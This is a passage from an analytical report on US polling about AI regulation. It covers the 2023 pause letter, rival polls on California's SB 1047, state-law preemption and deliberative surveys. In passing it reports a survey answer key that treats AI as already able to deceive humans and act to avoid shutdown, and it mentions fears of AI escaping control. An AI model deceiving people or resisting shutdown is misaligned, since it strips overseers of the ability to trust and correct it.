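Some accounts put the lowest level of support at 58%, probably because of rounding. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested".

### How much the experiment could detect

That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was small. About 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 7.5 points, and a bit more after weighting. The letter seemed to add 4 points of support, but the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 11. The critics' argument seemed to lower support by 1 point but could have lowered it by 8. If YouGov had run the experiment on the 20,810 people in its earlier poll, the margin would have been under 2 points.

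The question order may also have hidden an effect of the letter. All three groups had already answered questions about how likely AI and eight other threats were to end the human race, so even the group given no context had just been thinking about "profound risks". The letter might have mattered more in a poll that asked about the pause first.

The biggest change in the table was between two polls that used the same wording. Support for the letter version fell from 69% on April 3 to 61% in the later poll, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. The letter was fresh news at the time of the first poll. In the later poll, YouGov also changed the questions that came before this one and surveyed adult citizens instead of all adults. Any of these differences could have lowered support.

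The two sides also weren't equally matched. Respondents heard that more than 1,000 technology leaders supported the pause, but heard its opponents described only as "critics". No group heard the critics' argument without the letter, so the experiment can't show how much support the pause would get if people heard only a reason to oppose it.

### The Rethink Priorities version

A few days later, on April 14, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 respondents a more neutral question. From their answers, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimates that 51% of American adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Support was 9 points lower than in YouGov's two-sided version of the question.

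The researchers made several changes at once. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders" instead of critics. They also offered a neutral option. They recruited respondents from a different online panel, Prolific, and adjusted the results with a statistical model that estimates national opinion from how answers vary with traits such as age, education and party.

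The neutral option can't fully explain the lower support. If it had only given undecided people an answer to choose, both support and opposition should have fallen, but opposition was 5 points higher than in YouGov's two-sided version. The share of people who took no side was only about 4 points higher, at 24% compared with about 20%. Among those who did take a side, 67% supported the pause, compared with 75% in the YouGov version. Something else probably lowered support too, and the more evenly matched experts are a good candidate.

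Differences between the survey panels could also explain the gap on the pause. Elsey and Moss also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 70% said yes and 21% said no. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. That 15-point gap is larger than the one on the pause, although the wording was much closer. Public opinion may have shifted after GPT-4 came out, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people. Either way, the gap on the pause could easily have causes other than wording.

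Elsey and Moss warn that people may have been giving pseudo-opinions, their term for what this report calls non-attitudes. AI was not on most people's minds. In Elsey and Moss's survey, 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about its negative effects. But YouGov found that people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. If support had come mainly from people who had never thought about AI, it should have been lower among frequent users.

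### Slowing down, with and without a middle option

Other pollsters asked in 2023 about the pace of AI development in general. In AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI as new institute launches*, 72% of voters preferred to slow development down and 8% to speed it up. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for the institute on July 18–21, according to AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* (2023). Voters split 72% to 15% on a more detailed version of the question.

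With the extra detail, support for slowing down stayed at 72%, but the share who wanted to speed up nearly doubled. The share who took neither side fell from 20% to 13%. Among people who took a side, support for slowing down fell from 90% to 83%. An advocate could cite the steady 72% to argue that the detail made no difference, while an opponent could argue that it almost doubled the opposition.

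AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected three more questions asked by the pollsters Public First, Data for Progress and Ipsos. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes towards AI and its moral status, also asked about the pace of development in its 2023 AIMS survey.

| Pollster | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Slow down or speed up | 72% to 8% |
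| AI Policy Institute, with more detail | Slow down or speed up | 72% to 15% |
| Ipsos | The bigger risk is unchecked development, or regulation that slows development | 75% to 21% |
| Data for Progress | A message for slowing down or a message against it | 56% to 35% |
| AIMS | Development is too fast, fine or too slow | 49%, 30% and 2.5% |
| Public First | Slow down, keep about the same pace or accelerate | 33%, 39% and 11% |

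Support for slowing down was lowest on the two questions that let people approve of the current pace. In the Public First survey, the current pace was the most popular answer. Offering a middle option seems to affect the results far more than the arguments YouGov tested, though the samples and wordings also differ. Few people in any of these surveys wanted AI to go faster, but many of those who choose "slow down" over "speed up" may be fairly content with the current pace.

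Americans may be less content with the pace of AI development now. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the share who thought AI was developing too fast was 15 points higher than in the AIMS survey three years earlier. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The AIMS survey also included two opposite versions of a question about government regulation that slows AI development. When asked whether they supported it, 71% of respondents said yes, which leaves at most 29% who could oppose it. But 37% said yes when asked whether they opposed it. People's tendency to say yes evidently moved the result by at least 8 points, twice the largest gap in YouGov's experiment.

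### Supporting regulation and a pause at the same time

In the same AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause, 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI, and 63% supported a ban on developing such AI. Although these policies are very different, support for the ban on developing smarter-than-human AI was only 8 points below support for regulation that slows development.

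For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". In response, 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were unsure. Because the question combined a pause with regulations, supporters may have wanted either or both.

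The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey asked respondents to rate each approach separately and let them choose a neutral option. In that survey, 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least 37% supported both. That is at least half of those who supported heavy regulation.

The two answers can be consistent, since someone might want companies to stop now, prove that their systems are safe, and then continue under strict rules. But other results suggest that many respondents weren't distinguishing carefully between the options. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, lists the three most popular approaches as heavily regulated development, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. American companies need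 government approval to sell a new drug, but mostly not to sell software. The drug and software models were both more popular than the pause, so each had at least 64% support, and at least 28% of adults must have supported both.

The oddest answers came from people who work in AI or machine learning. They supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development. At least 4% must therefore have supported both, which is hard to make sense of as a policy. The group was presumably small, but the overlap exists among these respondents whether or not they represent the industry.

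A more charitable explanation is that people who rate proposals one at a time compare each with how things are now. Only 5% wanted expert-level AI developed as quickly as possible, so almost any restriction may have looked like an improvement. If so, respondents could support both a pause and regulation and still clearly prefer one. In the AI Policy Institute's toplines from June 2026, voters chose mandatory standards over a ban by 66% to 21%, which supports this explanation.

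Elsey and Moss had found some sign of a distinction in 2023 even without a forced choice. In their survey, support for FDA-style regulation was 19 points higher than support for a pause. Democrats supported that regulation more than others did, but support for the pause didn't vary by party. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people thought of the pause as something companies would do without the government. The 19-point gap partly reflects the answer options, though, because only the pause question had a neutral one.

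People who know less about AI may distinguish less between the two policies. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach among respondents with the lowest scores on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can already do, but it wasn't in the top three among those with the highest scores. But the high scorers were more likely to think that expert-level AI should never be developed, or only once it was shown to be safe and controllable (71%, compared with 45% of low scorers). Part of this difference is built into the test, which counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down.

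### Hearing an argument and accepting a cost

In YouGov's experiment, the two-sided version came closest to naming a downside of the pause. But it presented the loss of "enormous" benefits as something critics believed, right after mentioning over 1,000 technology leaders who disagreed with them. Respondents could therefore support the pause by deciding that the critics were wrong, whereas an "even if" question requires them to take the loss as given.

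The Future of Life Institute survey has a similar gap. In it, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so at least 47% of adults (83 + 64 − 100) saw this benefit and still supported an immediate pause on advanced AI. They seem to have accepted that a pause had a downside. But the institute didn't tell them how many years a pause might add to the search for a cure, and most people would consider six months, the length in YouGov's question, a small sacrifice.

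The YouGov experiment is decent evidence that the majority for a pause didn't depend on hearing only one side. Even on the Rethink Priorities question, the least favourable to the pause, supporters outnumbered opponents two to one. But the YouGov experiment is poor evidence that a real trade-off would make as little difference as hearing both sides did. In the Demand Progress survey, support for rules was 22 points lower when the question presented them as a trade-off with faster progress, although other changes in wording explain some of that.

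A yes-or-no question about a pause also doesn't let people choose something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a September 2026 poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In April 2023, people with that view had to decide whether a six-month pause counted as slowing down or stopping.

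## Rival polls on California's SB 1047 and on blocking state AI laws

Support for a pause varied by only a few points across the versions of YouGov's 2023 experiment, but they all described the pause in much the same words. In 2024, groups with opposite aims described California's SB 1047 very differently in their polls, and support among the state's voters ranged from 28% to 77%.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, assess each model's risks before release, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued over a model that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, if the developer had ignored its own plan or fallen short of industry best practice. These requirements were more demanding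 than those in the later SB 53, so the polls show how people react to the kind of rule that critics expect to slow development.

### Five descriptions of one bill

Two co-sponsors of SB 1047 paid for polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and Economic Security Project Action, an economic advocacy group, commissioned a national YouGov poll, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll by Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) summarises that poll's results.

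The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates regulation, ran four polls in California. The first was its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI wrote the questions for the last, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI.

| Poll, 2024 | Wording that helped the bill | Wording that hurt it | Support and opposition |
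|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May (800 likely voters) | Tests for "catastrophic harm to society", followed by "reasonable safeguards" | None | 77% support; opposition not published |
| AIPI, July (1,000 Californians) | Safety tests, cyberattacks, biological weapons, "appropriate safety precautions" | "Fear mongering", "red tape", companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | 59% to 20% |
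| Bold Decision for the Chamber, August (1,005 likely voters) | None | "Small startup companies", "tens of millions of dollars in fines", "state bureaucrats", lost jobs | 28% to 46% |
| YouGov for a co-sponsor, September (1,136 US voters) | Almost the same as in May | None | 78% to 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September (1,018 likely voters) | Safety protocols, audits, cyberattacks, biological weapons | A new state board, lawsuits, more centralised power, harm to open-source AI | 62% to 25% |

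Question wording probably caused the gap between the Chamber's poll and the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI), although nobody assigned the wordings at random. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports a poll from August 4–5 in which 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Bold Decision started interviewing for the Chamber four days later, too soon for a change in public opinion to explain the difference. Both polls surveyed California voters online. Bold Decision offered a "neutral" answer, which 26% chose, but the gap remains when those people are excluded. Among people who took a side, 72% supported the bill in AIPI's poll and 38% did in the Chamber's.

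### What the Chamber left out

The Chamber's question didn't mention safety tests or catastrophic harm, so respondents judged the bill without being told its purpose. It also said the law would make small start-ups pay fines if they disobeyed officials. But a small start-up would have needed a very large budget to fall under the bill. Garrison Lovely pointed out in The American Prospect that the bill's $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any known model.

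Other parts of the question had some basis. During the poll, the bill would have created a new state office, but to oversee compliance, not to "determine how AI models can be developed". Wiener removed the office from the bill on August 15, three days after the poll ended. A spokesperson for the Chamber told Lovely that the wording came directly from the bill, and highlighted the text on penalties.

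Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring" and called it a push poll, meaning campaigning disguised as a survey. Teri Olle, who directed one of the co-sponsors, called it "questionable at best and devious at worst". Both wanted the bill to pass, but a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill, whom Lovely didn't name, also called the question "really badly biased" and thought AIPI's wording much fairer.

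The critics focused on the question about the bill, but the one before it may also have mattered. In that question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and were then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. They had just been thinking about those jobs when they read that SB 1047 might drive them away.

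Even so, opposition fell short of a majority. The poll is poor evidence of what Californians thought of SB 1047, but it suggests that many would reject an AI law if they believed it would punish small companies and cost jobs. Much of the support for safety rules may depend on people assuming that large companies will bear the burden.

### What the supporters left out

The two co-sponsors' polls described the testing requirement fairly accurately but included no argument against it and no mention of cost. Few people would oppose "reasonable safeguards" against biological weapons. The Chamber's wording mentioned fines, while the co-sponsors' said that companies "could be held accountable by the Attorney General", a much gentler way to describe a lawsuit. The co-sponsors' 77% and 78% therefore come from stand-alone questions, like those in the Verasight poll.

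AIPI did give an argument against the bill, although "fear mongering" is an accusation against the bill's supporters and may have put some people off the opponents. Support in its polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% later that month. The first increase came from fewer people being unsure. Opposition also rose between those two polls, from 20% to 25%, and support among people who took a side went from 75% to 72%.

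In its early August poll, AIPI also asked whether companies should be able to redact information from the safety plans that SB 1047 would have made them publish. Of those surveyed, 51% said no and 25% said yes. Support for full disclosure was weaker than in Verasight's poll, where 89% said companies should disclose test results. The questions differ, but AIPI's is closer to what legislators argue about, because companies usually want to keep some details secret.

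### A wording that both sides helped to write

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, described AIPI's poll with Ball as an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people on opposite sides designed it together. The poll's main question listed the bill's requirements and gave an argument from each side. Respondents supported the bill 62% to 25%, which is probably the best single estimate of what Californians thought after hearing a short description. This result is much closer to the co-sponsors' results than to the Chamber's.

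But support was weaker in the questions that followed:

| What AIPI and Ball asked | For the bill | Against | Share for the bill among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose, after one argument from each side | 62% | 25% | 71% |
| Which side's arguments they agreed with more | 54% | 28% | 66% |
| Which side they agreed with, after reading who backed each | 48% | 33% | 59% |

The supporters named in the last question included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and many AI start-ups and investors. Between the first and last questions, the share siding with the bill fell by 18 points among Democrats, from 68% to 50%, but by only 6 points among Republicans. Some Democrats may have followed Pelosi or disliked agreeing with Musk, but this is a guess, because the arguments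 changed along with the names. Still, the drop suggests that a majority for a testing rule can shrink once party leaders take sides, and most polls on AI rules don't mention party leaders.

The legislature passed the bill in August by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign before the veto. Newsom objected that the bill covered models because of their size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. None of the five questions in the first table mentioned that objection.

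### Should Congress block state laws?

The California polls also differed on which government should act. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal level, and 25% said the state level. In the poll by AIPI and Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. The same person could choose the federal government in the first poll and California in the second, since they may prefer a national law but not want to wait for one.

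In 2025 this became a national dispute over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In November, Congress considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill.

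Groups that opposed these measures found that the public did too:

- Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) covers a poll with the firm Echelon Insights, which found strong opposition to the ten-year ban across the political spectrum.
- The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, and YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about the ten-year moratorium. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), 55% opposed it and 18% supported it.
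- The same two organisations asked about the defence bill in November, and opposition was 57% to 19%, according to EIN Presswire (2025).
- Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) covers polls in the districts of two members of Congress who proposed a preemption bill. According to the release, wide majorities in both districts opposed "efforts to weaken" protections against catastrophic AI risks, which is a loaded way to describe preemption.

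A poll commissioned by TechNet, a trade association of technology companies that had also opposed SB 1047, appears to show the opposite. Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters in June 2025 for TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), and 71% preferred "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence", while 29% preferred "50 individual states mandating their own development policies".

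TechNet's question had no "don't know" option and no option for having both federal and state rules. It didn't describe what the national policy would contain, so voters who wanted Congress to require strict safety tests and voters who wanted it to leave companies alone would both choose that policy. TechNet also didn't tell respondents that Congress might block state laws without passing any national rules, as the House provision would have done. Moore (2025), TechNet's chief executive, nevertheless cited the poll as a message to lawmakers debating whether to pause state laws.

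The order of the questions also favored the national policy. Before making this choice, respondents had said how concerned they were that China might win the AI race, and whether they agreed that a single national standard would let America set standards for the world. After choosing, they answered nine more questions, only one of which included an argument for state laws, and then chose again. This time 76% picked the national policy. When TechNet repeated the poll with 1,978 voters in November 2025, the share rose from 71% on the first choice to 75% on the second.

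These persuasive messages moved the result by only 4 or 5 points. One-sided information from SB 1047's supporters had about the same effect in the Binder poll, where support rose from 77% to 82% after respondents read more about the bill's provisions. In both sponsors' polls, the wording of the first question affected the result much more than the messages that followed.

### The half of voters that both sides can claim

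In June 2026, AIPI offered a third option, and it turned out to be the most popular:

| Which comes closer to your view? | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States may regulate AI until Congress passes a law | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| States may set their own AI rules | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| States may not regulate AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | 18% |

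AIPI added the first two rows and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority, at least for a while. A trade association could also add the first and third rows and report that 66% would accept national rules in place of state ones. Excluding unsure voters, the figure is 77%, almost exactly the share TechNet found when it made respondents choose.

The two sides' polls probably don't contradict each other. Most Americans seem to prefer one national set of rules, and most also don't want Congress to block state AI laws before those rules exist. Only the second preference applies to a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025.

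It is harder to tell what the half who chose the middle answer would want if Congress passed a weak law. AIPI didn't say whether "federal legislation" would be stricter or milder than the state laws it replaced. Someone who chose that answer expecting Congress to require safety tests might want California to keep its own law if Congress required only a published safety plan.

### Checking the headline against the question

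Sponsors on both sides also changed the meaning of their results when they summarised them. In TechNet's poll, 68% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the capacity to find security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet (2025) dropped the word "national" in its press release and wrote that 68% thought these authorities shouldn't set "security standards", which turned a fairly uncontroversial statement about defence into a rejection of state safety rules.

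Supporters of SB 1047 did something similar with a forced choice. The headline of Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) came from a question on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option. The previous question included that option, and 78% of voters supported the bill while 12% opposed it. When unsure voters had to choose, support rose 2 points and opposition rose 8, so the bill's lead shrank from 66 points to 60. A campaign page for the bill, *Help spread the word!*, then said that 80% of Americans supported it, although few people outside California can have known about the bill before YouGov described it to them.

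*California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, the AI Policy Institute's press release on its July 2024 poll, reports 73% support for making companies test large models for catastrophic capabilities. The full results show 67% support for that requirement and 73% for an emergency shutdown. This is probably a copying mistake, but it inflates the figure for safety testing by 6 points.

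Pollsters with different interests from groups like AIPI also find majority support for caution on AI. Eichen and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found in April 2025 that 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In June 2026 the public-affairs firm Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 voters whether the country should move quickly on AI to lead the world or carefully to manage its risks, and 68% chose carefully while 25% chose quickly.

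It is less certain how firmly people hold these views. AIPI's July release also left out a question on whether state legislators should vote for SB 1047. Only 47% said yes, 15% said no and 38% weren't sure, although 59% of the same respondents had said they supported the bill. At least 12% of respondents therefore supported the bill without saying that their legislators should vote for it.

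## Surveys that give people arguments before they answer

Many voters in the SB 1047 polls learned about the bill from the question itself, so what they knew about it depended on who wrote the question. The Program for Public Consultation (PPC), a research group at the University of Maryland, tries to avoid this by briefing people and showing them arguments from both sides before they decide. When it did this for AI rules in the summer of 2025, most respondents thought an argument that regulation would hurt innovation was convincing, but most still chose the regulation.

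PPC calls its method a policymaking simulation because it puts respondents in roughly the position of a legislator before a vote. For PPC's first AI survey, experts on each side of the debate reviewed the whole text, and PPC revised it in response to their comments (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*).

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation [PPC], 2025) surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between July 30 and August 7. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes, and PPC gives a margin of error of 3 points. To catch bogus answers, PPC asked people what they had done in the past week and included winning an Olympic gold medal among the options.

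### How the survey worked

1. Respondents read what AI is, where people use it and what it might achieve, including new drugs and several trillion dollars of economic growth.
2. They read about problems that AI had already caused, such as wrong information and biased treatment. They also read that some experts fear AI programs could escape human control, and that others think such fears are exaggerated.
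3. They learned that a government can either act after a product has done harm or try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.
4. They read a proposal.
5. They rated ten arguments, starting with one in favour and then alternating between the two sides.
6. They read the proposal again, rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

The proposal closest to a safety testing rule was mandatory "pre-testing" of new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or government benefits. The government or a third party it had verified would check that each program was secure, had no unintended bias, and followed regulations and good professional practice. A program that failed "would not be approved for general use".

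This fairly strict approval rule isn't designed for frontier AI. A program that screens loan applications may be far less capable than a frontier model, and the tests look for bias and legal violations, not knowledge of weapons. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people weigh arguments about AI rules than of how many want frontier models tested.

### Accepting the argument and choosing the rule

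The main argument about innovation was that the government should wait for clear evidence of a problem, because trying to anticipate every harm would slow development and raise costs for businesses, which would pass them on to consumers. So much caution, the argument went, would "hurt innovation and we could lose out on many possible benefits of AI". Sixty percent of respondents found this convincing (20% very and 40% somewhat).

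The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) had asked about the same ten arguments in February 2024. The 2024 figures below come from its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Argument | Found it convincing, 2024 | Found it convincing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **For pre-testing** | | |
| The government has a duty to prevent mass harm, as with drugs | 86% | 83% |
| Companies cut corners, so caution is worth some lost innovation | 84% | 84% |
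| AI errors have already cost people wages and homes | 87% | 84% |
| Companies have used AI to harm their own customers | 87% | 82% |
| Many AI programs are biased | 81% | 77% |
| **Against pre-testing** | | |
| Too much caution will hurt innovation | 51% | 60% |
| Industry can deal with risks faster than government | 59% | 64% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable | 56% | 62% |
| Companies have their own reasons to avoid harming customers | 49% | 59% |
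| Federal officials would build their own bias into the tests | 66% | 69% |

After being given the arguments, 79% favoured pre-testing and 20% opposed it. Since 60% found the innovation argument convincing, at least 39% of adults (60 + 79 − 100) must have found it convincing and still favoured the rule. That is about two-thirds of those who found the argument convincing, and the real share is probably higher.

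A larger share of respondents found each argument against the rule convincing in 2025 than in 2024, by 3 to 10 points, but support for the rule was only about 1 point lower. Four of the five arguments in favour did slightly worse, so the 2025 respondents weren't simply readier to call any argument convincing. The opponents' case seems to have become more convincing without changing many people's conclusion. Some of the change may come from differences in the samples, since PPC's 2024 survey used 3,610 registered voters from another supplier.

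The party results moved much more than the total:

| | Innovation argument convincing, 2024 | Innovation argument convincing, 2025 | Favour pre-testing, 2024 | Favour pre-testing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 53% | 65% | 76% | 84% |
| Democrats | 49% | 57% | 88% | 81% |
| Independents | 55% | 53% | 71% | 63% |

Republicans went from less supportive than Democrats to slightly more supportive. The change of president may be one reason, because the government would run or supervise the tests, and people may trust it more when their own party is in charge. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to support testing by government experts. But the Republican lead in 2025 is small, and other results from the same survey suggest the opposite. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly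 Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 74% support in the most Republican states and 85% in the most Democratic ones.

Independents were the least convinced by the innovation argument in 2025, yet they were also the least supportive of the pre-testing rule. They were the least convinced by every argument in favour of it too. Half of them had heard little or nothing about the concerns over AI, compared with about a third of Republicans and Democrats, so many of them may have found the whole debate unpersuasive. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to find each argument against pre-testing convincing but still favoured it, so people can evidently call an argument convincing without giving it much weight.

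### What arguments add to an "even if" clause

Someone who doubts that a rule has a downside can agree to a question with an "even if" clause without taking the downside seriously. PPC's respondents read why the downside would arise, who would bear it and what the country might lose, and PPC then asked whether they found this persuasive. Most did, so it is hard to attribute the 79% to people not having considered that rules might have a downside.

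PPC's director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans are wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". This is a fair reading, but the survey doesn't quite establish it. The innovation argument made several claims, and a respondent could have called it convincing only because they agreed that AI programs are unlike drugs. PPC didn't ask whether people expected pre-testing to slow AI down.

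The final question also included no downside to the rule. The 40% who found the innovation argument unconvincing could favour the rule without expecting to lose anything, and so could some of the others after reading the next argument. That argument, which 84% found convincing, was that it was better to be cautious "even if it means slowing down some innovation", and that caution would strengthen confidence in American AI products. People who think rules are worth a sacrifice and people who think rules are good for business would both have agreed with part of it.

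The 20% who found the innovation argument very convincing could be the same 20% who opposed the rule. But among independents, 37% opposed pre-testing and only 15% found the argument very convincing, which suggests that opposition had other sources too.

### Disclosure and large-scale AI

PPC also asked about a transparency rule that would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained an AI program. Respondents read two arguments for the rule and two against. Opponents argued that disclosure could leak intellectual property, which 59% found convincing, and that it resembled a search without a judge's approval, which 66% found convincing. After reading the arguments, 74% favoured the rule, including 77% of Republicans, 76% of Democrats and 61% of independents. In 2024, 72% favoured it.

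Support for disclosing training data was 5 points lower than support for pre-testing, although a test that can keep a product off the market is usually the heavier burden. In the Verasight poll, which gave no arguments, disclosing test results and independent review tied at 89%. The two disclosure rules differ, and people may see training data as more private than test results. Still, the public does not always support transparency rules more than testing rules.

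Only the 2024 survey included the item closest to frontier AI, a proposed treaty on "large-scale AI programs". Under the treaty, countries would ensure that humans could always shut such programs down, and an international agency would inspect them. Respondents read that some experts feared these programs could become uncontrollable and that others thought this unrealistic. Kull and colleagues report that majorities found the arguments on both sides convincing and that 77% wanted the United States to work for the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

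### What critics could say about the arguments

The biggest omission from PPC's five arguments against pre-testing is China. None of them mentioned a rival country, although PPC's press release opens with the White House's argument that regulation would keep the United States from dominating AI. PPC wrote the arguments for its 2024 survey and reused them almost unchanged. Polls that name China have produced some of the closest results on AI rules, so an argument about losing the AI race to China might have convinced more respondents than the ones PPC used.

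A critic could also point out that only one side had a concrete example. Supporters of pre-testing could tell respondents about people whom a faulty program had wrongly accused of fraud, some of whom lost their homes. Opponents made general claims about markets, innovation and bureaucracy, but gave no example of a useful product that regulation had delayed or stopped.

Dial tests by the consultancy Engagious (2026) suggest that real events may persuade people better than predictions do. In these tests, people register their reactions to a message as they hear it. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risk were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and saw a sizable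 persuasive effect. Engagious didn't assign messages at random, so the results are only tentative evidence.

The briefing wasn't entirely neutral either. Before respondents had read any arguments, it called pre-testing a "preventative approach" and compared it to drug testing, and the first argument in favour relied on the same comparison. But PPC presented an opposing argument last, and that argument, about biased officials, was the most successful of the five.

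A more basic problem is that PPC gave everyone the same briefing without first asking their views, and had no control group, so its results don't show whether the arguments raised support, lowered it or had no effect. Stanford University did use control groups in a Deliberative Poll, in which participants discuss an issue as well as reading about it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67 people respectively. Like PPC's proposal, that law is about automated decisions, not generative AI.

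### Experiments with articles about AI's benefits and risks

Randomised experiments can measure how an argument affects opinion, though most have tested messages about AI in general. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) describes an early experiment in which some respondents read a sentence about AI improving lives and solving problems, and others read one about danger and the possible end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, had no effect.

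In May 2024, a team of American researchers ran a survey with longer reading material. They recruited 3,165 adults from an online panel and gave everyone a short definition of AI. A control group then went straight to the questions, while the others first read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered topics such as health care, jobs, public safety and education.

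Respondents answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on areas such as jobs and health care | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further AI development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
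| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The risks article had the larger effect on every outcome, but it moved opinion on regulation much less than opinion on AI itself. A shift of 0.21 is equivalent to about one reader in five moving up one step on the seven-step scale.

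The benefits article made readers keener on developing AI without making them significantly less keen on regulating it. This result bears more directly on whether people see rules and development as compatible, because if they thought of regulation mainly as an obstacle to AI's benefits, reading about those benefits should have made regulation seem less important. However, the article didn't mention that rules might delay the benefits, and an argument that did might have worked differently. In another online experiment, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment did reduce support for regulation.

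The experiment has some weaknesses. The question about regulation didn't mention safety tests or disclosure, and no group read both articles. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't do the same for the control group, so the groups may have differed slightly in patience as well as in what they had read.

### A politician's statement in three countries

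Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a larger experiment that did include a two-sided message. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, after publicly registering their plan for the study. They randomly assigned people to read no statement or one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

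- The optimistic statement said AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them.
- The pessimistic statement said they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement said the future was uncertain, and promised to do both.

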